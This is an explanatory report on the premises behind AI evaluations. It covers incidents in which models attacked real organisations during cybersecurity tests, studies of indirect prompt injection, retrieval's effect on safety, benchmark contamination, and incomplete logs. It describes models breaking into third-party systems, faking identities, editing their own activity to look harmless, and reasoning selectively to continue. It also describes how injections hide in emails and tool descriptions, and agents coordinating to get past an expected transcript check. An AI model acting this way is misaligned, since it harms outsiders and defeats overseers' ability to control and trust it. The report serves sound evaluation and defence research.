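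An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to quit, but the command for ending the task didn't work because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into a third party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise, and read one person's private information. Only 1% of its reasoning steps raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated party.

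### Operational failure or misaligned models

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). Evaluators had told the models there was no internet access and asked them to attack a target. The models believed, "arguably reasonably" in the company's words, that the systems they found were simulated. None pursued a goal of its own. The internal research model, the newest of the three models then involved, stopped once it realised its target was real.

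Anthropic soon moved away from this view. By 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a security failure and two alignment problems, but acknowledged that the false statement about the internet may have contributed. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now found biased reasoning, in which models interpreted evidence selectively to justify their actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

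The September assessment keeps part of the July account. Anthropic still thinks the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. But it changed its view of how the models would have behaved if they had known the truth. This matters to an evaluator because correcting the prompt should fix the problem if the models attacked only because of a false statement. If they would have attacked anyway, the test revealed something about the models that also applies elsewhere.

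### What the models did when researchers changed the evidence

Anthropic investigated this by resampling. Its researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, changed what the model had just read, and let the model continue from there many times. If a false belief was causing the attack, stronger evidence that the internet was real should have made the model stop.

When evidence of a real network appeared just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs. It abandoned its original route completely only when the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

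The researchers also showed each piece of evidence from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. These copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, while the model in the incident had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of cases. Anthropic takes this gap as a sign of bias, but the false prompt may explain some of it. The separate copies saw none of the earlier context, and a sensible reader who has been told that there is no internet should need more evidence to conclude that a system is real.

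Suppose that, after reading the prompt, the model thinks there is a 1% chance that its internet access is real. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is 20 times as likely on a real network as on a simulated one would raise this to about 17%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to about 80%, and Mythos 5 saw far more than two signs that the network was real. So although the prompt is a decent excuse for the model's initial mistake, it does little to excuse the hundreds of actions that followed.

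Mythos 5's answers to questions don't help justify its actions. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, and 13% of the time otherwise. Tools for reading the model's internal state gave some hints of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive.

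Opus 4.7 was missing information about permission. The table shows how often it acted against the real company when the researchers added different information.

| Added information | Any action against the company | Attempts to change data, get past logins or scan for weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing a business registered years ago | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
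| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so further proof made little difference. It responded well to being told it had no permission, so a prompt listing the permitted targets might have prevented its attacks. Its behaviour therefore fits the July account better than Mythos 5's does.

Resampling makes the internal research model's decision to stop look less reassuring. When the researchers reran the model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If each block of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time, but if its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth. When the model had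 a working command for ending the task and a promise of no penalty, however, it quit in every run within four turns of finding that its target was down.

Resampling is an imperfect way to settle the dispute. The edited transcripts already contained much of the model's earlier activity, and a model tends to continue what it has started. In the longer replays, another Claude model invented the responses from the network. Other AI models graded the results, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. Because the researchers edited the runs partway through, the experiments can't show how the models would have behaved if the prompt had been accurate from the start.

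Mythos 5's training offers some further evidence that the prompt wasn't the whole problem. Anthropic had trained one version partly on exercises meant to teach alignment, including impossible tasks in which the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It released a version trained without them, which its employees found more usable. A version it later trained with a broader set of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now regards leaving the exercises out as a mistake.

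### The replication in 150 runs

To avoid the problems of resuming old transcripts, Anthropic also built new scenarios with its internal version of Petri. The model had to solve a capture-the-flag task on a realistic simulated internet, where the only solution lay outside the stated scope. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system.

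In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did at least one of these things 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models were clearly better than Mythos 5, but no better than the earlier Opus 4.7 (22%) and Opus 4.6 (21%). Mythos 5 therefore looks more like an outlier than part of a steady improvement. The result also weakens the July account's tentative suggestion that more advanced models respond more appropriately.

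Anthropic warns against taking the percentages as rates for ordinary use. The auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the percentages. The scenarios were also simulated, so any model that concluded it was in a simulation was correct. Nobody knows how often a deployed model is given an impossible task with unclear limits.

The third warning is the hardest to deal with. In 76% of Mythos 5's severely harmful runs, it appeared to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but described the people it encountered as bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both the infrastructure and the people were real. This could be evidence that Mythos 5 wouldn't hurt real people, or that it will find a reason to think they aren't real.

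### The UK incident, where the internet was open on purpose

An incident at UK AISI helps to separate these readings, because the evaluators hadn't falsely told the models that the network was closed. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models in July 2026. The institute had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It hadn't told the models to stay away from outsiders, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

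Models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

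Mythos 5 therefore attacked real targets without being told that the internet was absent, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a false prompt was the main cause of its behaviour. The comparison isn't clean, because a misconfigured task prompt in some of the UK runs also misled the model into believing that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. But the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

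*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much true information the model needed before it would stop. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the history of a run with a summary so that the model can keep working. The researchers added facts to this summary showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, then let Mythos 5 continue with simulated tools. In parallel, they asked the model directly about its situation.

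After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every observed run. When a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was also added, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Most of the seven models in this experiment showed a similar gap between answers and actions, but when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three. The researchers also catalogued clearly invalid arguments that models gave about whether the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All these arguments favoured simulation, the conclusion that would let the model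 continue, whereas honest confusion should have produced some mistakes in the other direction.

The researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Their results look rather different from Anthropic's for the models that both organisations tested.

| Model | Any severely harmful action, Anthropic | Attempted delivery of malicious code, Järviniemi and colleagues |
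|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Some of the difference comes from definitions, since Anthropic's measure includes faking an identity, an earlier and easier step than delivering code. Still, Mythos 5.1 looks worrying in one set of scenarios and almost harmless in the other. Both teams found Mythos 5 by far the worst of the four models, and this ranking deserves more trust than either set of percentages.

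### Behaviour under a belief

A test result describes how a model behaves under its interpretation of the situation, and every prompt evaluators write influences that interpretation.

| What the prompt leads the model to expect | The surroundings are simulated | The surroundings are real |
|---|---|---|
| A simulation | An ordinary cybersecurity exercise | Anthropic's four incidents |
| The real world | An alignment audit with Petri | Ordinary deployment |

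Evaluators can rarely test ordinary deployment safely. In an alignment audit, they present a simulated world as real and need the model to believe it. In a cybersecurity exercise, they may truthfully tell the model that nothing is real, so they learn how it behaves when it thinks its actions have no victims.

A simple model shows how far apart the results could be. Let s be the probability that the model takes its surroundings to be simulated. Then

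P(harm) = P(harm | thinks simulated) × s + P(harm | thinks real) × (1 − s)

Suppose a model acts harmfully in 40% of difficult tasks when it thinks they are simulated and in 1% when it thinks they are real. If the system prompt in an exercise convinces it that the tasks are simulated 90% of the time, evaluators would measure a harmful rate of about 36%. If it wrongly suspected a simulation 2% of the time in deployment, the rate there would be about 1.8%. The rate measured in the exercise would be about 20 times the deployment rate, but nearly half of the harmful actions in deployment would still come from tasks the model mistook for simulations.

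The calculation also assumes that a model forms its belief before deciding what to do. A model with biased reasoning may instead conclude that the situation is simulated because that conclusion lets it continue. If an impossible task pushed s up to 50%, the harmful rate in deployment would rise to about 20%, even though the model was no more willing to harm people it believed to be real.

Another reason Mythos 5 fits the formula badly is that its stated belief changed a great deal with the evidence, while its actions hardly changed until the evidence became unmistakable. For such a model, bad behaviour in a simulation probably predicts behaviour in deployment better than the model's stated excuse would suggest. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. They add that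 some models also write this in deployment.

The opposite error arises when a model behaves better because it suspects that its alignment is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs in the 100 scenarios, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Their lower attack rates might reflect better alignment or better recognition of the test, and the researchers can't tell which. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra presents the other problem. It attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

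If a model refuses to attack even though it thinks the scenario isn't real, that is fairly strong evidence of restraint, unless it also thinks someone is grading its restraint. Before relying on such a result, evaluators would have to check for both suspicions, mostly by reading the model's reasoning.

### Instructions instead of claims

Anthropic has since asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to phrase limits as instructions, writing "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If a misconfigured network makes the second statement false, a model that finds a working connection may reasonably wonder whether the connection is fake. The instruction applies whether the network is open or closed. Anthropic also wants every prompt to state which systems are in scope, and wants evaluators to confirm beforehand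 that the sandbox is sealed and the task can be solved.

Clear instructions help, but models don't follow them reliably over long runs. When Anthropic's researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read. When three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. In these incidents, hundreds or thousands of actions followed the system prompt. The reminders were user messages inserted mid-run, so the figures may not apply exactly to a system prompt.

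Adding explicit limits to the system prompt also changes what the test measures. A model that stays within those limits has shown that it follows them when they are written down, but operators won't always think to write them. Evaluators could run the same scenario with and without the limits, in a sealed environment, and report both results. Operators could then see how much of the model's good behaviour depends on the prompt.

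## Benign retrieval

Strangers write much of what a deployed model reads after the operator's system prompt. The premise of benign retrieval is that none of this text was written to steer the model and none of it gives away the test.

"Steer" needs some care, because useful text is full of instructions. A software project's installation guide tells a coding agent which commands to run, and the agent should usually follow it. The premise fails when the text directs the model towards something its user didn't ask for and wouldn't want. An example is an email that tells an assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger when the user only wanted a summary. This is an indirect prompt injection, and three other problems resemble it:

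- A user's own attack: the person typing tries to make the model break its rules. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim.
- Poisoned training data: this changes the weights, so the effect follows the model everywhere. An injection works only while the hostile text is part of what the model is reading.
- Wrong information: an assistant that repeats an outdated opening time from a web page has given a bad answer, but nobody has taken control of it.

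Models are vulnerable to injections because instructions and data reach them as a single stream of tokens. Nothing in the architecture separates the two, as Shkolnikov explains in *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026). Developers could train a model to ignore every instruction in retrieved text, but that would make it a poor assistant. AgentDyn, a benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses to test a safeguard, includes both helpful and hostile instructions from third parties.

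### One email to Copilot

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw it called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved that email, the instructions could make it send confidential information to the outsider. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been harmed.

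The danger came from combining a stranger's text, access to private files and a way to send information out, so a test has to include all three to find such a flaw.

### From AgentDojo to the public competitions

Early measurements used fixed collections of attacks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated an office suite, a workplace chat service, a travel agency and an online bank. It had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and paired every task with every goal in the same setting, which produced 629 cases. A program checked whether the attacker had succeeded, for example by looking for a payment to the attacker's account. The benchmark didn't use a model as the scorer because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the scorer too.

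The 2024 agents completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even when nobody attacked them. Attacks on the best agents succeeded in under 25% of cases, and in 8% when a separate detector screened the text. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions. The 629 cases provide less evidence than their number suggests, because each attacker goal in the banking tasks is reused in 16 cases.

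Since then, the security company Gray Swan has run two large public competitions with AI developers and government institutes.

| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |

The last row doesn't show that models failed to improve over the year, because the two competitions used different models and scenarios, and the 2025 one also counted users' own attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions in the 2025 competition, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. Among attacks that tried to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% for indirect and 4.2% for direct. An evaluator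 who had tested these agents only with hostile users would have badly underestimated the danger from hostile documents.

The 2026 competition defined success more strictly. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the agent did what the attacker wanted. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to show no sign that it had done so. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and a marketing email contained instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the agent complied, a user who saw only the summary would have no reason to suspect anything.

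Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants beat Opus at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and Gemini in all 37. A customer with one low-value agent may care most about the rate per attempt, while one facing a determined attacker should probably look at how many scenarios anyone broke.

These conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They also ran most of the models without extended reasoning, which may have made some of them easier to fool.

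Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* cites the Claude Opus 5 system card, which reports that no attack on the model succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, the true success rate of similar attacks could still be as high as 2.3%. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

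Claude Mythos 5 scored 2.6% on that benchmark, which Anthropic described at the model's release as the best result yet. The same model attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Resisting a stranger's instructions and showing restraint while pursuing its own task are evidently different properties of a model, and a good score for one is weak evidence of the other.

### The same instruction in different places

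The 2025 competition can't show why indirect attacks worked better, because participants wrote different attacks for different scenarios. In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) kept the wording of each harmful instruction fixed and changed only where it appeared. They wrote 98 cases and tested ten open-weight models. Each instruction appeared once in the user's message and once in text from a tool (a program the model can call), either in the description of what the tool is for or in the tool's output. The same tools were available in both versions, and a program checked whether the model carried out the instruction. No model took the harmful action when the instruction was removed.

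The table gives the success rates for two of the three groups of cases. The rates for user messages can be calculated from the differences that Syed and Yasaei report.

| Cases | Where the instruction arrived | Models trained for agent work | General models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cases | User's message | 60% | 90% |
| Same 50 cases | Tool's description | 53% | 46% |
| 24 other cases | User's message | 26% | 43% |
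| Same 24 cases | Tool's output | 7% | 17% |

Both kinds of model trusted their users most. This is consistent with the results of the 2025 competition, because the models there had rules to enforce against users, while Syed and Yasaei gave theirs no system prompt.

Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat a tool's description as instructions and its output as data, citing success rates of 53% and 7%. But those figures come from different cases with different wording, and the instructions written for tool outputs also did worse in the user's message. A fairer comparison is how much of its success rate in the user's message an instruction kept when moved to a description or an output. For the agent models, instructions kept about 88% in a description and 26% in an output, so the conclusion holds. For the general models, they kept 51% and 38%, a much weaker contrast.

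Agents increasingly use tools that other companies publish, and they read each tool's description. An evaluator who plants injections only in emails and web pages could therefore miss the greater danger in tool descriptions. The absolute rates probably don't apply to real products. When Syed and Yasaei ran the same models on cases from another benchmark based on real tools, the attacks succeeded only 1.8% to 20.8% of the time.

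### Attackers who adapt

A fixed attack is one that somebody wrote before seeing the defence and never revised. Results against fixed attacks overstate safety because developers can tune a defence, even unintentionally, to stop the specific attacks being tested. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any specific attack, and designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. Real attackers can also try many versions in private and use only the one that works, so the attack they send is not an average one.

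Dziemian and colleagues, citing *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), write that adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Shkolnikov found a smaller drop in effectiveness for a defence that strips commands out of retrieved text and labels what remains by source. It stopped 94% of attacks not used in its development and 87% of adaptive attacks, so the share that got through more than doubled, from 6% to 13%.

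Practising on an easy target doesn't seem to be enough to beat a robust model. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on every model. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model that anyone can practise on privately, worked on Opus 4.5. So an attacker who wants to beat a robust model may have to practise on that model or on one nearly as robust, which gives the developer some chance of noticing.

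Developers can include an adaptive attacker in their tests. Anthropic, for example, tests its browser agent against a program that tries and combines many injection techniques known to be effective. This is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks, though it could still miss a technique nobody has thought of yet.

Another approach is to limit what a successful injection can do. In Shkolnikov's system, ordinary code outside the model decides whether an action may go ahead, based on the request's source, not its content. He proves that outside text can't authorise an action, whatever its wording. The proof assumes that nobody has compromised the operator, the code that checks actions or the program that carries them out, so evaluators still have trust assumptions to examine. Hostile text can still distort what the model writes.

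### A hundred hostile documents

Even a low success rate adds up when an agent reads a lot. If each hostile document has a 1% chance of taking control of an agent, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 such documents succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Most documents aren't hostile, of course. If a share h of all documents is hostile, each of those succeeds with probability r, and the agent reads n documents, the chance becomes

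1 − (1 − hr)^n

If one document in 1,000 is hostile and attacks have the same 1% success rate, an agent that reads 10,000 documents has about a 9.5% chance of falling for at least one attack. An alignment test that uses only harmless emails sets h, the share of hostile documents, to zero, so a pass provides no information about r, the attack success rate.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because some hostile texts are much more likely to succeed than others. Only 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded in the 2026 competition. But when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally worked on, at least half succeeded again. An average of 1% may therefore combine a few texts that often work with many that never do.

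Suppose that 2% of hostile texts work half the time and the rest never work, so the average success rate is also 1%. The danger from 100 hostile documents then depends on how many different texts they contain.

| What the 100 documents contain | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100 different texts | 63% |
| Ten texts, each in ten documents | 18% |
| One text in every document | 2% |
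| One text that the attacker knows to work half the time | Almost 100% |

In the first three rows, the average number of successes is one. With a single copied text, there are usually no successes, but if the text works, it works about 50 times. A developer with many customers might see no successful attacks for months, then find that one message had compromised many of them at once.

Attackers reuse texts. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. The last row of the table is the most worrying because a competent attacker would test a text before sending it out. The chance of success can exceed 63%, since seven copies of a text that works half the time are enough to raise it to 99%.

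Measuring success rates at several numbers of attempts can show which pattern is closer to the truth. On a benchmark of strong attacks from the 2025 competition, a single attempt produced the forbidden behaviour in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. After ten attempts, the rate was close to 100% for most models. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time, so the success rate on that benchmark rose at least as fast as independence predicts.

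For Opus 5, the reported 2.0% after 15 attempts would mean about 0.13% per attempt if the attempts were independent, and about 13% after 100 attempts. If the 2.0% instead came from a few badly defended scenarios, the figure might hardly rise with more attempts. Readers can't tell which is the case from one number, and few developers publish more. VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures and found that only one gave success rates for a range of attempts, from 1 to 200.

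### Harmless documents and harmful questions

Retrieval can change a model's behaviour even if nobody has tampered with the documents. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the user's question. One might expect this to make the model safer, since the passages give it reliable information.

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested how retrieval affects safety, using 5,592 harmful questions and 11 models. Each model answered every question once without retrieval and once with the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Another model judged whether the answers were unsafe. Eight of the 11 models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, generally for the worse. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

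The obvious explanation is that Wikipedia supplied dangerous information, but two AI judges found harmful material in only 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs. With the other 94.7%, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. The total is a weighted average:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%

Even perfect filtering of the documents would have lowered the rate only from 9.2% to about 7.9%. GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.6% without retrieval to 11.4% with harmless passages, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

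An and colleagues read some of the unsafe answers and found that models had misused harmless information. In one case, a model turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on avoiding pursuit. Models also added dangerous details from their own knowledge, although the researchers had told them to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training mostly covers questions asked without documents, so a model summarising documents is not in the situation where it learned to refuse.

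Their experiment changed two things at once by giving the models both documents and an instruction to answer from them. It also relied on AI judges to decide which documents were harmless. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled the documents more closely in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They asked five open-weight models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear on Wikipedia, under four conditions. The table shows how often each model answered correctly.

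| Model | No documents | Documents with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

A correct answer isn't always harmful, so three AI judges also rated the responses for safety. All five models gave unsafe responses most often when the documents contained the answer. Documents on the same topic without the answer raised the unsafe rate clearly for Qwen and slightly for Phi-4, while the rates for the other three models stayed near or below their baselines. Unrelated documents gave the lowest rates, which suggests that neither the extra length nor the presence of documents alone makes a model unsafe.

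That last result is less reassuring than it looks, because models given unrelated documents often declined on the grounds that the answer wasn't in them, without mentioning that the request was dangerous. A better search engine could remove that protection by finding documents that do contain the answer.

The two studies disagree about how much harmless documents weaken a model's safety, possibly because of differences in the models or the judges. Some passages that An and colleagues counted as harmless may have contained part of an answer. Judges of unsafe text are also unreliable, and the three in the later study agreed only moderately with one another. The finding that safe documents generally make a safe model unsafe now looks too strong, but it seems to hold for some models.

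Both studies support the narrower conclusion that a refusal rate measured without retrieval doesn't carry over to a product with it. Retrieval can also make a model safer against some attacks, since An and colleagues found that prompts crafted to break a model's safeguards often worked on a bare question but failed once retrieval was switched on. Neither study covers the current leading models, so developers need to measure the effect themselves, with the search system and document collection their customers will use.

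### Tests with answers on the web

An agent with web access may come across a copy of the test it is taking. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) examined three Perplexity search agents on three well-known sets of questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the dataset, with answers, on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. One agent worked out its own answer, then found the published one and switched to it.

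The questions the agents found online might have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and asked those questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%, which confirms that the leaks had helped. Across a whole benchmark, that amounts to half a percentage point at most, which could still change the order of two closely matched models. Blocking one site doesn't solve the problem, because copies and discussions of the questions exist elsewhere.

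How often an agent finds the answers varies widely with the agent and the benchmark. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish search results that merely point to a benchmark, pages that contain a question's wording or source, and pages that contain both question and answer. They tested Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks. The agent found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an old and widely copied benchmark, but to only about 3% of those in MedQA. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions.

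Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, but that figure deserves some caution. It matches the gap between the agent's overall score on 149 difficult questions (24.8%) and its score on those for which no benchmark pages turned up (20.8%), yet the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149. On MedQA, the agent scored higher on the questions without such pages than it did overall. Questions with and without such pages probably differ in difficulty, so Han and colleagues' method of blocking the source and asking again gives better evidence.

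Anthropic used a similar method on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. In March 2026, a month after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, it corrected the model's system card because an improved detector had flagged 11 unintended solutions by a team of agents. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the agents still solved eight of them. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the best result by a single agent, Anthropic marked three newly flagged solutions as wrong without rerunning them, and that score also fell by 0.24 points. The corrections are small, but the original detector had missed all of these cases, and it is unknown how many the improved one misses.

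All of these examples concern capability. A leak that inflates the score on a test of dangerous abilities makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution. In an alignment test, a leak would more likely give false reassurance. A web page that describes the scenario and what the scorer looks for could serve as an answer key, and a model that read it could behave well for the rest of the run and badly elsewhere.

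Evaluators can avoid this by keeping their scenarios private or by inventing every page the model sees, as Petri's auditor does. For tests that need the live web, Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the agent's searches and the pages it opened so that outsiders can look for leaks.

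## Faithful logging

Faithful logging is the premise that a transcript gives a true account of the run. Outsiders can find leaks in an agent's published searches only if the log lists every search and what it actually returned. Checks on the other premises also depend on faithful logging, since evaluators usually use the same log to see which prompt the model received and which pages it read.

Suppose a user asks a model to tidy a folder, and the model deletes a file it should have kept. If the log omits the deletion, this violates completeness, the assumption that the log contains every run and every action. If the log shows that the model renamed the file instead, this violates integrity, the assumption that nobody has altered or faked an entry. If the log records the deletion correctly, along with the model's written explanation that the file was a duplicate, but something else led the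 model to delete it, this violates interpretation, the assumption that the recorded reasoning reflects what drove the action.

Each of these failures can happen while the other two assumptions hold. The assumptions an evaluator needs depend on the conclusion they want to draw. They can ignore the model's explanations if they only want to count deletions, but they will probably rely on them to predict what the model will do in other folders.

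### Transcripts that the first search missed

Anthropic learned in 2026 how easily a set of runs can be overlooked. Its July report on Claude models that had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests drew on a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, all from runs in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic used AI agents for the search because of the volume of text and because it wanted to disclose its findings quickly. They found three incidents, involving six runs.

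In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. The models in those runs had also had internet access, and in January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's systems. The transcript had existed all along, so the gap was in the search, not the logging. Missing logs would have had the same effect on readers of the July report, who learned of three incidents when there had been four.

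Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

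This is much better evidence than the first search provided, but it still depends on two filters. The first filter dropped any run without visible signs of internet access, and in the second, Claude judged the conduct of other Claude models. Finding all four known incidents is a useful but small check on the filters, because a search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still catch all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The check was also lenient, since the people who designed the search already knew about those four.

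### When the missing runs are the bad ones

Gaps in a log do little harm if they are random. Suppose a model behaves harmfully in 100 of 10,000 runs, and the logging software loses 200 runs. If it loses them at random, about 98 harmful runs remain among the other 9,800, and evaluators still measure a rate of about 1%. But if harmful runs crash more often and account for 50 of the 200 lost runs, evaluators will find only 50 harmful runs in the remaining 9,800. They will then report a rate of about 0.5%, half the true rate, even though the log contains 98% of the runs.

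In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, the containers (sealed software environments) in which agents worked sometimes reset, wiping the agents' recent activity from their transcripts. METR found weak circumstantial evidence that the agents' own tampering experiments had caused some of the resets. If so, the transcripts were least complete around the behaviour that investigators most wanted to see.

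Evaluators who know how many runs they started can at least count the missing transcripts. If they started 3,000 runs and have 2,970 transcripts, all clean, the failure rate across the 3,000 runs could be anywhere from zero to 1%. Reporting only the clean transcripts would hide this range.

### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark of capture-the-flag tasks in which an agent must exploit a stated flaw in a program. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Many of the tasks were probably impossible to complete as intended. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

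On 8 July, agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them used the resulting message board over the next five days, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the flaw. But they thought they couldn't simply submit it, because they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. They had read in their instructions that other approaches would fail, and they found support for this in the benchmark's published paper. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, but much of the work on the board went into getting past one.

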